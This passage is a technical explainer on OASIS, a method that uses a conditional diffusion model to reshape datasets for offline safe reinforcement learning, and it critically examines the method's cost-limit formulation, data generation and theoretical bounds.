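# OASIS: reshaping datasets with a diffusion model for offline safe reinforcement learning

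## Learning a safe policy from recorded data, and how the data can mislead it

OASIS (short for "conditional distribution shaping") is a method for offline safe reinforcement learning, in which a computer must learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour how to act while keeping a measure of harm under a limit. OASIS trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model, on the recordings, uses the model to produce a new dataset of behaviour with low harm and high reward, and trains an existing learning algorithm on that dataset. Yao, Cen and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

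Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the action (or the probabilities of actions) in each state. With a car or an industrial plant, the trials can do damage, and a reward for finishing quickly leaves out things that matter, such as avoiding hitting people. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) describes the situation that offline safe reinforcement learning is meant for, in which there is a batch of driving records, some of them of unsafe attempts such as high-speed collisions, and no chance to collect more.

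### The constrained decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Each step yields a reward r and a nonnegative cost c. Rewards and costs t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later steps count for less.

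For example, in one of the simulated tasks that Yao and colleagues use, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle and staying close to its line, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond a boundary on either side. A trajectory τ is the record of one run. Its reward return R(τ) is the total reward along it, and its cost return C(τ) is the total cost, which for this car is the number of steps out of bounds.

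The goal is to find the policy π that will

maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces and κ is the cost limit. The solution, π⋆, is the best safe policy. With κ = 20, the car may spend 20 steps per run out of bounds on average.

The limit κ is a soft constraint, which means it has to hold only on average over whole trajectories. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from a hard constraint, which allows no violation at any step. A policy can therefore count as safe and still occasionally produce a run with a cost of 60, provided that its other runs have costs low enough to keep the average within κ.

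### Why an offline learner misjudges unfamiliar actions

Many algorithms in this area estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the data, but π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in s′, and the data may contain nothing like it. In that case, the value in the target is a neural network's extrapolation from other actions and can be arbitrarily wrong.

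Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The estimates can be too high or too low, but the policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose overestimated ones, and the target then carries the overestimates back into the values of earlier states. An agent that can still act in the world will try the overrated action, get a worse result than estimated and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction because it can't try the action.

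They showed how much damage this does by training DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did far worse in every trial. A second experiment showed that even expert data do not prevent the problem when the learner can choose actions outside the data. The agent learned from a million steps recorded from a trained expert, but it soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

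Safe learning adds a second Q-function, for cost, which suffers from the same errors. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the DSRL benchmark of 38 datasets, that underestimating the cost almost removes the penalty for unsafe behaviour and makes the policy risky, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. Small biases rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, but they do when the cost has to stay below a threshold, presumably because the learner then needs the level of the cost as well as the ranking of the actions.

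The usual remedy is regularization, a training penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy (the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings). This helps because the estimates are better supported near the recorded data.

### Pricing cost, then adding the pull towards the data

A learning algorithm cannot easily optimize one quantity while holding another under a limit, so the standard approach folds both into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost:

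J(π, λ) = −E[R(τ)] + λ · (E[C(τ)] − κ), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes π to make J smaller and changes λ to make J larger. While the cost exceeds κ, the bracket is positive and λ climbs. Once the cost drops below κ, λ falls again, at the lowest to zero. (The equation printed in *OASIS* has R(τ) inside the bracket as well. This has to be a misprint, since cost would then disappear from the objective and the multiplier would punish reward.)

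To see how λ affects training, suppose in an invented example that κ = 20 and that the best safe policy has an expected cost of 20 and an expected reward of 500. Its cost equals κ, so J = −500 whatever λ is. A more reckless policy with cost 50 and reward 650 has J = −650 + 30λ. Minimizing J selects the reckless policy over the safe one at λ = 0, but the safe one above λ = 5. A cautious policy with cost 5 and reward 200 has J = −200 − 15λ, which is the lowest of the three once λ passes 20. Training therefore finds the best safe policy only if λ settles between 5 and 20.

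Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the traditional update for the Lagrange multiplier only adds up past violations, which makes the cost and the multiplier swing back and forth during training. They added a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast it is changing. The resulting PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a common device in control engineering, damps the swings.

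For offline learning the objective gains one more term:

J_off(π, λ) = J(π, λ) + w · L(π, πᴮ)

Here πᴮ is the behaviour policy as it appears in the dataset, and L measures how far the learned policy departs from it. The positive weight w sets how strongly training penalizes that departure and, unlike λ, stays fixed throughout. A simple choice for L is the squared difference between the learned policy's action and the recorded one.

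### BCQ-Lag

The algorithm that OASIS trains on its generated data, BCQ-Lag, puts these pieces together. Its base is BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as their answer to extrapolation error. BCQ chooses an action in stages:

- A generative model, trained on the dataset, proposes several actions that resemble the recorded ones for the current state.
- A small network shifts each proposal, by no more than a fixed amount Φ.
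- A Q-network scores the shifted proposals, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

During training, BCQ keeps two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates, which penalizes actions whose value is uncertain. The number of proposals and the size of Φ determine how closely the agent follows the data. BCQ roughly imitates the recordings with a single proposal and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its errors, with very many proposals and a large Φ. BCQ thus regularizes by restricting which actions the agent considers.

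The "Lag" (Lagrangian) part adds a Q-function for cost, which learns in the same way with c in place of r, and a multiplier that weighs predicted cost against predicted reward. The implementation by Liu and colleagues adjusts the multiplier with the PID rule. In the setting of Stooke and colleagues, the agent keeps acting during training, so the controller can respond to costs the agent has incurred, but an offline learner has only the cost that its Q-function predicts.

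### How regularization turns bad data into a bad policy

Regularization makes sense when the recorded behaviour is worth staying close to. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that if the behaviour policy is partly unsafe, a learner may be unable to stay close to it while keeping cost under the limit. Discarding the unsafe records removes this conflict, but it also removes the highest-reward behaviour, so the resulting policy earns less reward.

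Liu and colleagues found this trade-off with plain imitation in their benchmark. Learners that copied all the data earned more reward but broke the limits, while those that copied only safe trajectories mostly kept to the limits but earned less. Xu and colleagues wanted, in principle, to stitch pieces of safe and unsafe behaviour into trajectories that are both safe and rewarding, and the OASIS generator is an attempt at this.

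Yao and colleagues call the underlying problem safe dataset mismatch, the gap between the behaviour in the dataset and the best behaviour that respects the cost limit. A plot on their project page shows each trajectory as a point, with cost on one axis and reward on the other. A star at the cost limit marks the best safe policy. One cluster of points lies at low cost and low reward, another at high cost and high reward, and regularization pulls the learned policy towards whichever cluster it trains on.

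The two clouds harm training in different ways. Using the invented numbers, suppose first that the recordings come from the reckless policy (cost 50, reward 650). Copying that policy incurs no regularization penalty, so its J_off is −650 + 30λ. The best safe policy is penalized for its distance from the data. If that penalty is 90, its J_off is −410, and λ has to exceed 8, rather than 5 as before, for the safe policy to have the lower J_off.

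Raising the multiplier on cost would restore safety in theory, but two problems get in the way in practice. First, the recordings contain few safe actions, so the predicted cost of such actions is largely guesswork, and the multiplier may be adjusted using a wrong estimate. Second, BCQ-Lag's generative model mostly proposes actions like the recorded ones, and the agent cannot choose a safe action that the model never proposes, however large the multiplier is.

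Recordings from the cautious policy (cost 5, reward 200) can lead to a poor policy even if every estimate is accurate. The cautious policy's cost is under the limit, so the multiplier λ drops to zero. Copying this policy gives J_off = −200, while the best safe policy gives −500 plus the regularization penalty. If the penalty exceeds 300, the cautious policy is the better solution under this objective, and training stays with it. The multiplier doesn't prevent this because it only penalizes cost above the limit, and nothing in the objective penalizes leaving the allowance unused.

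### Tempting and conservative data

The formal definitions compare policies with π⋆. Write V_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy and V_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. Then

- π is tempting if V_r(π) > V_r(π⋆);
- π is conservative if V_r(π) < V_r(π⋆) and V_c(π) < V_c(π⋆).

A dataset has the same label as the policy that produced it. The labels depend on expected values, so a tempting dataset can contain some trajectories that stay under the limit.

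Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit, even though cost is not part of the definition. If a tempting policy had an expected cost of κ or less, it would be a safe policy with more reward than π⋆, which is impossible because π⋆ is by definition the safe policy with the most reward. The concept and this proof come from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, a study of attacks that corrupt what an agent observes.

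The argument requires measuring returns the same way throughout, but *OASIS* states the goal in undiscounted returns and the two definitions in discounted ones. A safe policy that collects its reward early could have a higher discounted reward than π⋆ but a lower undiscounted one. The 2022 paper avoids this problem by using discounted values throughout. The example here uses undiscounted totals throughout, which works equally well.

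That paper also proves that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly κ, at least if policies may carry an extra indicator variable. Suppose instead that the best safe policy had a cost of only 14 and a reward of 480. A policy that chose at random before each run, using the reckless policy one time in six and the safe one otherwise, would have an average cost of 20, still within the limit, and an average reward of about 508, so the first policy could not have been the best. The example therefore puts the best safe policy at the limit, with cost 20 and reward 500.

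Against that policy, three logs (sets of recordings, each from a single policy) come out as follows:

| Expected cost of the log | Expected reward of the log | Comparison with cost 20, reward 500 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 650 | more reward | tempting |
| 5 | 200 | less reward, less cost | conservative |
| 40 | 400 | less reward, more cost | neither |

The log at (40, 400) fits neither definition, because its reward is too low to be tempting and its cost is too high to be conservative. It is also a bad log to learn from, since a policy that stays close to it breaks the cost limit and gives up reward.

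Pooling logs alone does not solve the problem. Combining two runs from the conservative log with every run from the tempting one gives an average cost of 20, which is at the limit, but an average reward of only 350. A learner that reproduced this mixture would be safe, but its average reward would be 150 lower than that of the best safe policy.

The labels also depend on the limit. If an operator raises κ from 20 to 60, the policy behind the first log becomes safe. If the new best safe policy earns more than 650 at a cost of 60, that log changes from tempting to conservative, even though its records are the same.

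Yao and colleagues argue that tempting and conservative datasets are prevalent in offline safe learning because optimal policies are rarely available to collect the data, but they do not count real datasets. The premise is plausible, since anyone who already had the best safe policy would have little need to learn one. It supports the claim that most logs miss the target, but it does not show how many of them are tempting or conservative and how many resemble the log at (40, 400).

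## How OASIS generates a new dataset

Regularization pulls a policy towards whatever data it trains on, so one way to get a better policy is to change the data without changing the learning algorithm. Yao and colleagues call this distribution shaping, which means changing which states and actions a dataset contains, and how often each appears, before a policy trains on it. They first tried a simple version without a generator, in which the learner trains on the same recordings but samples the good ones more often.

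### Reweighting the recordings

In this experiment every trajectory τ gets a weight, all of its steps share that weight, and each step counts towards the training objective in proportion to it. The formula is the exponential of a score, a form that Yao and colleagues took over from work on reward-only offline learning:

w(τ) ∝ exp(α₁ R(τ)² + α₂ (C(τ) − κ)²)

They set both coefficients to 1. The sign in front of α₂ looks wrong, because with a plus sign the weight grows with the distance from the cost limit, and trajectories far above the limit gain the most. The invented policies from the previous section make this concrete. Take one typical trajectory from each, and measure cost in multiples of the limit (20) and reward in multiples of 650:

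| Trajectory | Exponent with a plus sign | Exponent with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| reckless (cost 50, reward 650) | 3.25 | −1.25 |
| cautious (cost 5, reward 200) | 0.66 | −0.47 |
| best safe (cost 20, reward 500) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With the plus sign, the trajectory most worth copying gets the lowest weight of the three, and the reckless one gets about 14 times as much. The minus sign ranks them sensibly and is probably what Yao and colleagues meant, but the instructions for their public code list no reweighting script, so they don't show which sign the experiment used.

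Reweighting worked on a dataset that covered the whole range of costs and rewards. (This is another reason to suspect a misprint, since the printed formula would have steered the learner towards unsafe trajectories.) Reweighting did not work on a tempting dataset, which holds very few safe trajectories, because it can increase their influence but can't add new ones. If a dataset holds five safe trajectories, weights large enough to make the policy safe leave the learner with little more than those five to learn from.

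The unsafe runs still contain useful segments. In Car-Circle, the task with the two boundaries, a run lasts up to 300 steps. A car that spends 50 steps of a full run out of bounds spends the other 250 within them. A single weight on the whole trajectory treats the safe and unsafe steps alike. Yao and colleagues therefore used a generative model that works on short segments and can stitch the good ones together.

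### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. Training starts from a real example x₀, written as a list of numbers, and mixes in random noise over K steps until almost none of the example is left. At step k, the mixing rule is

x_k = √(1 − β_k) · x_{k−1} + √β_k · (fresh noise)

where the numbers β_k come from a schedule fixed in advance. Because the noise is Gaussian, the steps collapse into a single formula, and training can jump straight to any noise level:

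x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_k is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step k, so it shrinks as k grows.

Suppose ᾱ_k = 0.64, the clean value is 1 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1. A neural network receives 1.1 and the step number k, and must predict the noise. If it predicts 0.5, we can recover the clean value: (1.1 − 0.6 · 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.

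The network usually cannot determine the answer exactly. The same 1.1 could also come from a clean value of 1.375 with no noise, so the best prediction is an average over the possibilities, given what real data look like. Generation therefore proceeds gradually. It starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and runs the network again. After K rounds, the result should resemble the training data without copying any one example.

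### Training the generator on cost and reward

In OASIS, an example is a segment of 32 consecutive states. Actions are added later. A Car-Circle state consists of 8 numbers, so the model generates 256 numbers at once. In the appendix of the July 2024 preprint, Yao and colleagues report 20 denoising steps, batches of 256 segments and a learning rate of 0.00003. The network is a U-Net, which compresses its input in stages and then expands it.

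Each segment comes with a condition, y = [C(τ), R(τ)], the pair of its cost return and its reward return. The network ε_θ sees this pair along with the noisy segment, and training minimizes the squared error of its noise prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, y, k)‖²

The loss averages over segments, noise levels and draws of the noise, and it does not reward safety. The network predicts better if it uses the condition, because a low cost return makes it more likely that the clean states lie inside the boundaries. It learns what low-cost and high-cost segments look like, and OASIS chooses between them later.

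With probability 0.25, training blanks out the condition, so that in an average batch 64 of the 256 segments have none. One network thereby learns to denoise both with a condition and without one. Generation uses both abilities through a technique known as classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_k, ∅, k) + g · (ε_θ(x_k, y, k) − ε_θ(x_k, ∅, k))

The symbol ∅ stands for the blank condition and g for the guidance weight, which is 2 in OASIS. If the network outputs 0.1 for some entry without the condition and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.1 + 2 · (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would ignore the condition, and a weight of 1 would give the plain conditional output, 0.3. A weight above 1 amplifies the condition's effect. This makes the sample match the target more closely but may make it less realistic, since the network didn't predict 0.5 either with or without the condition.

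Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to classifier guidance, which trains a separate model to predict a property such as cost from a half-denoised sample, then uses that model's gradient to steer the denoising. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on several DSRL tasks such predictions had only a low and unstable correlation with the true cost. OASIS doesn't need to predict cost from noisy segments, because its denoising network takes the cost target as an input.

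### From noise to a training set

Besides the diffusion model, OASIS trains three smaller models on the original recordings. An inverse dynamics model f̂(s, s′) infers which action leads from one state to the next, and two labelling models, r̂(s, a, s′) and ĉ(s, a, s′), predict the reward and the cost of a step. The generator then produces a segment as follows:

1. Draw a start state from the recordings and fill the other 31 places with noise.
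2. Choose a condition [Ĉ, R̂] with a cost target Ĉ no higher than κ.
3. Run the 20 denoising steps with guidance, putting the start state back in first place each time.
4. Infer an action for each pair of neighbouring states with f̂.
5. Label each step with r̂ and ĉ.

A segment of 32 states gives 31 transitions, each with a state, an action, a next state, a reward and a cost. OASIS repeats the procedure to build a dataset, and BCQ-Lag trains on it instead of the recordings.

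The labels are probably easy to get right in the simulated tasks. In Car-Circle, with the centre of the circle as the origin, the cost depends only on whether the car's sideways position |x| exceeds a fixed value. Apart from a term specific to the robot, the reward is

(x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − radius|)

Both labels can thus be computed almost entirely from position and velocity. A cost that depended on something missing from the recorded state, such as a pedestrian outside the sensors' range, would be much harder to label, and BCQ-Lag would train on the wrong labels as if they were correct.

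The inverse dynamics model returns an action for any pair of states, even a pair that no action could connect. If the diffusion model generates a car that jumps sideways, no step in the pipeline rejects the jump, and the dataset gains a physically impossible transition.

### Choosing the condition

Yao and colleagues use three different cost targets, all at or below the limit κ to express the safety preference. A dataset built around a single target would cover fewer situations, and BCQ-Lag would again have to guess the value of actions outside it. According to the preprint, the reward target comes from the range of rewards in the original data. This seems prudent, because asking for far more reward than any recording achieved would force the network to extrapolate.

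It is not entirely clear how a cost target relates to κ, because the limit applies to a whole run, while the paper describes the condition as the return of the generated segment. If every 32-step segment had a cost of 20, a 300-step Car-Circle run would have a total cost of nearly 190. A target just under κ = 20 is therefore safe only if the condition refers to the whole run, or if some rescaling accounts for the difference in length.

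The cost limit κ affects the generator only through the cost target. So an operator who changes the limit can keep the trained diffusion model, choose new targets, generate a new dataset and train a new BCQ-Lag agent on it.

Fixing the start state made no significant difference to the quality of the data, according to a footnote in the proceedings version of *OASIS*. Yao and colleagues took the practice from Decision Diffuser, a method that Ajay and colleagues proposed in 2022. Decision Diffuser uses its generated segments as plans, which have to begin at the agent's current state, but any realistic segment can go in a training set.

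### Computing time and code

Training the generator takes about 4 hours and training BCQ-Lag about 1.5 hours, according to the preprint. Together they take more than three and a half times as long as BCQ-Lag alone, and Yao and colleagues list the longer training as one of the method's two limitations. If the limit changes, only data generation and BCQ-Lag training have to be repeated.

The public code follows the same order, with scripts for training the models, generating a dataset and training the agent. The default cost limit is 20. Trained models and generated datasets are available for all six tasks in the paper's main comparison, so readers can check the results by training only the agent. Yao and colleagues later updated the dataset for the Car-Run task, and an agent trained on the new version may not match the published score.

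### Do the data follow the condition?

OASIS depends on the generator producing data that match the condition it is given. To test this, Yao and colleagues generated datasets under a range of conditions and plotted the average reward and cost of each, scaling the conditions and results the same way. Both averages rose and fell with the target values in the conditions.

If those averages depend on the labelling models, they could look right even where the labels are wrong. Maps of the car's position in the Car-Circle data offer a more direct check, since cost in that task depends only on position. The original recordings mix safe and unsafe runs, and a single model trained on them generated clearly different datasets under two conditions. Under [0.1, 0.5], where the target cost is low and the target reward is medium, the generated positions cluster between the two boundaries. Under [0.75,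 0.75], where the target cost is much higher and the target reward is also higher, they move out towards the line of the circle, where the reward is highest.

The paper compares OASIS with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) trained on the same data and given the same conditions. A CVAE compresses each example into a short code and learns to rebuild the example from the code and the condition together. Its position maps, average rewards and average costs were nearly the same under both conditions. When it rebuilt ten recorded trajectories under [0.1, 0.5], the results were almost identical to the originals. This is probably because the code already contains enough information to rebuild the trajectory, so the CVAE can reach a low training error without using the condition.

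OASIS and the CVAE differed in the same way with a simulated drone that flies in a circle. Given a target of low cost and medium reward, OASIS generated paths that stayed out of the restricted area, while the CVAE generated plausible paths that did not reflect the target.

These tests are good evidence that the generator controls where the generated car or drone goes. They give less information about whether the car or drone could actually follow that path, because none of them replays the inferred actions in the simulator to check that the predicted states result. The trained agents' scores test this only indirectly. The CVAE is a weak baseline because it ignores its condition, so the comparison doesn't show whether another kind of generator could work as well as diffusion.

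### Generating data or planning at run time

OASIS uses its diffusion model only to generate the dataset, before the agent first acts. Most earlier work on diffusion for control used the model to choose actions directly. Decision Diffuser, for example, generates a segment of future states under a condition such as a high return and infers the action that leads to the first of them, so the diffusion model is the policy, or at least the main part of it.

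Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), by Chen and colleagues, is a recent planner of this type for safe learning. It generates a trajectory segment, executes only the first few steps and then plans again. OASIS combines cost and reward in one condition, but SDGD separates them. It applies the cost limit through classifier-free guidance, then uses the gradient of a learned reward predictor to steer the plan towards more reward. Since high reward and high cost often occur together in the recordings, this steering can also raise the cost. To counter this, Chen and colleagues train the reward predictor on returns that include a penalty for every segment that incurs cost in the steps about to be executed.

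SDGD stayed within the cost limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks, and on 21 of them it earned the most reward of any method that did so. It can also follow a limit that changes during a run without retraining, whereas an OASIS agent is tied to the limit its dataset was made for. However, a planner has to repeat the denoising every time it replans. With the OASIS settings, that would mean 20 steps with two network outputs each, one with the condition and one without. BCQ-Lag only has to propose and score a handful of actions, which suits a robot with little computing power or little time to decide.

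A planner acts immediately on any unrealistic segment it generates. In OASIS, such a segment is one of many in the training set, and BCQ-Lag still weighs predicted cost against predicted reward when choosing an action. This protection is weaker if the errors are systematic, because the agent then learns from the same mistake many times.

Training data can be generated without diffusion, at least when reward is the only concern. *FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) builds each synthetic transition in stages, with separate models for the state, the action, the next state, the reward and the signal that a run has ended. On twelve reward-only benchmarks, agents trained on these transitions matched agents trained on data from SynthER, a standard diffusion generator, and FaST generated its data more than 90 times faster.

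Because FaST generates actions in a separate stage, it can also improve on the recorded behaviour. For each generated state, it can draw ten candidate actions and keep the one with the highest estimated advantage, which is how much better the action should be than the usual recorded behaviour. Agents trained on this data did better than agents trained on the real data in 11 of 12 settings where the recordings were mediocre. The method did not help on mixtures that included expert behaviour, and Campa and colleagues traced the failure to the advantage estimates. A version for safe learning would also have to rank the candidates by predicted cost, and those predictions are subject to extrapolation error too.

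## What the two theorems prove, and what they assume

Yao and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Theorem 1 bounds how far the generated data can be from the behaviour of the best safe policy π⋆. Theorem 2 uses that distance to bound how far the trained agent's expected cost can exceed κ.

### From mismatch to cost

Both theorems use the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

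D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. If one car spends 10% of its time out of bounds and another spends 30%, the distance between those two distributions is 0.2.

To compare policies, the proof uses the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

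d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's expected discounted cost V_c is then its average one-step cost under these shares, divided by (1 − γ). If no step costs more than C_max, the averages for π and π⋆ differ by at most C_max · Σ |d_π − d⋆|, which is 2C_max times the total variation distance.

That distance splits into two parts by way of an intermediate distribution that has the states of π⋆ and the actions of π. Between d_π and the intermediate distribution only the states differ, and between the intermediate distribution and d⋆ only the actions differ. Finally, Yao and colleagues replace the learned policy's states with the states in its training data, d_D, and arrive at

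|V_c(π) − V_c(π⋆)| ≤ 2C_max/(1 − γ) · [ D_TV(d_D(s), d⋆(s)) + E D_TV(π(·|s), π⋆(·|s)) ]

where E averages over the states that π⋆ visits. The first term in the bracket is the state mismatch and the second is the action mismatch. Bad data can enlarge the first directly and the second through regularization.

The factor in front of the bracket is large: in Car-Circle, where C_max = 1, it is 200 for the common choice γ = 0.99. The two mismatches must then sum to at most 0.005 to guarantee that the costs differ by at most 1. If they sum to 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 100 and is uninformative, because no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

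That factor is twice as large as it needs to be. The argument comes from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* by Xu, Li and Yu (2020), where rewards can range from −R_max to R_max. Costs in OASIS are never negative, so their averages can differ by at most C_max · D_TV, and a factor of 100 would be enough. The figures below still use the published factor.

### Theorem 1: the distance of the generated data

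The score function of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its density. At any point, it gives the direction in which the density rises fastest. A diffusion model estimates the score implicitly, because the score at a given noise level is the best noise prediction times −1/√(1 − ᾱ_k). In the earlier example with a noisy value of 1.1, the estimated score is −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. The negative sign means that more probable values lie below 1.1.

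Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions:

- Assumption 1: for some condition y⋆, the score of the generated states differs from the score of π⋆'s states by an average squared error of at most ε_score². (The printed formula leaves out the square.)
- Assumption 2: the actions that the inverse dynamics model infers differ from those of π⋆ by at most ε_inv on average, measured by KL divergence.

KL divergence is another measure of the difference between distributions. Pinsker's inequality converts it to total variation, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), which explains the square root in the result:

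D_TV(d_g(s, a), d⋆(s, a)) ≤ Õ(ε_score · √K) + √(ε_inv/2) + C(d⋆, L, K)

Here d_g is the distribution of the generated data, K is the number of denoising steps, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term comes from errors in the score and the second from errors in the inferred actions. The last term covers errors that remain even with a perfect score. It depends on L, a limit on how sharply the score of π⋆'s states can change between states.

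### Theorem 2: the agent's excess cost

Training on the generated data adds one more source of error. Assumption 3 is that the learned policy stays within an average KL divergence of ε_reg from the policy implicit in the generated data. This is the job of regularization. Inserting everything into the cost bound, and using the fact that π⋆ itself respects the limit, gives

V_c(π) − κ ≤ 2C_max/(1 − γ) · [ Õ(ε_score · √K) + C(d⋆, L, K) + √(ε_inv/2) + √(ε_reg/2) ]

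The square roots make the requirement stricter than it looks. With the factor of 200, an ε_reg of 0.00005 allows an excess cost of 1, even if every other error is zero.

Yao and colleagues use Theorem 1 to explain why a diffusion model is a suitable generator, and Theorem 2 to explain how reshaping the data helps the agent that trains on it. The second explanation is reasonable, though limited. An agent that has to stay near its data will have a cost near that of π⋆ if the data resemble π⋆'s behaviour. The first is weaker, because any generator with an equally small distance to d⋆ would give the same guarantee.

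Neither theorem proves a performance improvement, because neither compares an agent trained on generated data with one trained on the original dataset. The paper's conclusion nevertheless refers to a "theoretical guarantee of performance improvement".

### Finding the right condition

Assumption 1, the most important, is that some pair of target cost and target reward makes the generator reproduce the states of the best safe policy, π⋆. This is close to assuming that the method works. The generator learns only from the recordings, so if they contain nothing like some part of π⋆'s behaviour, there may be no such pair.

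The theorems don't help a user find a good condition, even if one exists. A user can base the cost target on the cost limit, but the matching reward target is the reward of π⋆, which is unknown. Checking a candidate condition would require samples from π⋆, or from a good substitute trained by trial and error in a simulator.

The experiments also differ from the theorem in using three cost targets instead of one. If a third of the data match π⋆ exactly and the other two thirds come from distributions at a distance of 0.15, the whole dataset can be 0.1 away from π⋆, and the bound then allows an excess cost of 20. In practice the lower cost targets probably make the agent safer. The bound cannot reflect this because it depends only on the distance from π⋆, not on whether the data are too cautious or too risky.

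### The number of denoising steps

The last term of Theorem 1, C(d⋆, L, K), looks like a harmless constant. It comes from a convergence theorem that Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*. They treat noising as a process that runs for a time T, and generation as N steps of length h = T/N. Up to a constant factor, they bound the distance between the generated and the true distribution by

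√KL · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + L·m₂·h) · √T + ε_score · √T

The first term arises because generation starts from pure noise, while noising the data for a finite time leaves a trace of it. KL is the divergence between the data and pure noise. The second term is the error from taking steps of finite length, where d is the number of dimensions and m₂ measures the typical size of the data. The third term is the network's error.

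In the OASIS proof the same bound appears as

√KL · e^(−K) + L(√d + m₂) · √K + ε_score · √K

This is the original with h = 1 and T = K, which removes the step size and the benefit of taking more steps. In the original, quadrupling the number of steps for a fixed T halves the part with √(dh) and quarters the part with m₂·h, whereas quadrupling the number of steps in the OASIS version doubles both parts.

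The resulting term is also too large to be useful. For Car-Circle, d = 8 and K = 20, and L is at least 1 in Chen and colleagues' theorem, so L√d · √K is at least 12.6, before counting m₂. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so unless the unknown constant factor is very small, the bound in Theorem 1 holds for any two distributions.

Restoring the step size would correct the direction of the effect but not the size of the bound. Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows as L²d/ε², up to constants and logarithms. For L = 1, d = 8 and ε = 0.005, that is on the order of 320,000 steps. This is a worst-case guarantee. Diffusion models often work well with far fewer steps, but the guarantee cannot explain why 20 are enough.

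The original theorem also requires an accurate score at every noise level, whereas Assumption 1 covers only clean states. Suppose π⋆ spends 90% of its time in one cluster of states and 10% in a distant one, and the generator reverses these shares. Within each cluster, the two distributions have almost identical scores, because the score depends on the local shape of the density and hardly at all on the cluster's total share. The average score error is therefore tiny, but the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.8. At high noise levels the clusters overlap, so the wrong shares do affect the score.

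Chen and colleagues' analysis also does not cover the classifier-free guidance that OASIS uses. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) develops a separate theory for models trained this way. It also distinguishes results that assume a good score estimate from results on how well a model can learn the score from data. Theorem 1 assumes a good estimate, so it does not show how many recordings OASIS needs.

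### A gap in the proof

The cost bound at the start of this section depends on replacing the learned policy's states with those in the data. Yao and colleagues justify this by asserting, without proof, that the learned policy's state distribution generally lies between those of the data and π⋆. That assertion can be badly wrong.

For example, a car might drive on a narrow road that it cannot rejoin after leaving. Each step off the road has a cost of 1 and a reward of 0. The best safe policy, π⋆, never leaves the road, and the training data match its states exactly, so the state mismatch is 0. The learned policy has a 1% chance of steering off at each step on the road, so the action mismatch is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a cost difference of 2, but the learned policy's discounted cost is almost 50.

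The error arises because small mistakes lead the car into states that are not in the data and that π⋆ never visits. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proved a lemma that bounds the state mismatch between two policies by γ/(1 − γ) times their action mismatch, with the action mismatch averaged over one policy's states. For the car, the bound is 0.99, and the true state mismatch is about 0.5.

Assumption 3 has a related problem. It limits how far the learned policy departs from the data on average over generated states, but the proof applies the same limit to the average over states that π⋆ visits. The policy could depart much further from the data in states that π⋆ visits but the generator rarely produces. Switching from the first average to the second can add as much as the total variation distance between the two state distributions.

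Both gaps can be closed. Write Δ for the state mismatch between the generated data and π⋆. Combining the lemma with the correction to Assumption 3 gives

V_c(π) − κ ≤ 2C_max/(1 − γ)² · [ Δ + √(ε_inv/2) + √(ε_reg/2) ]

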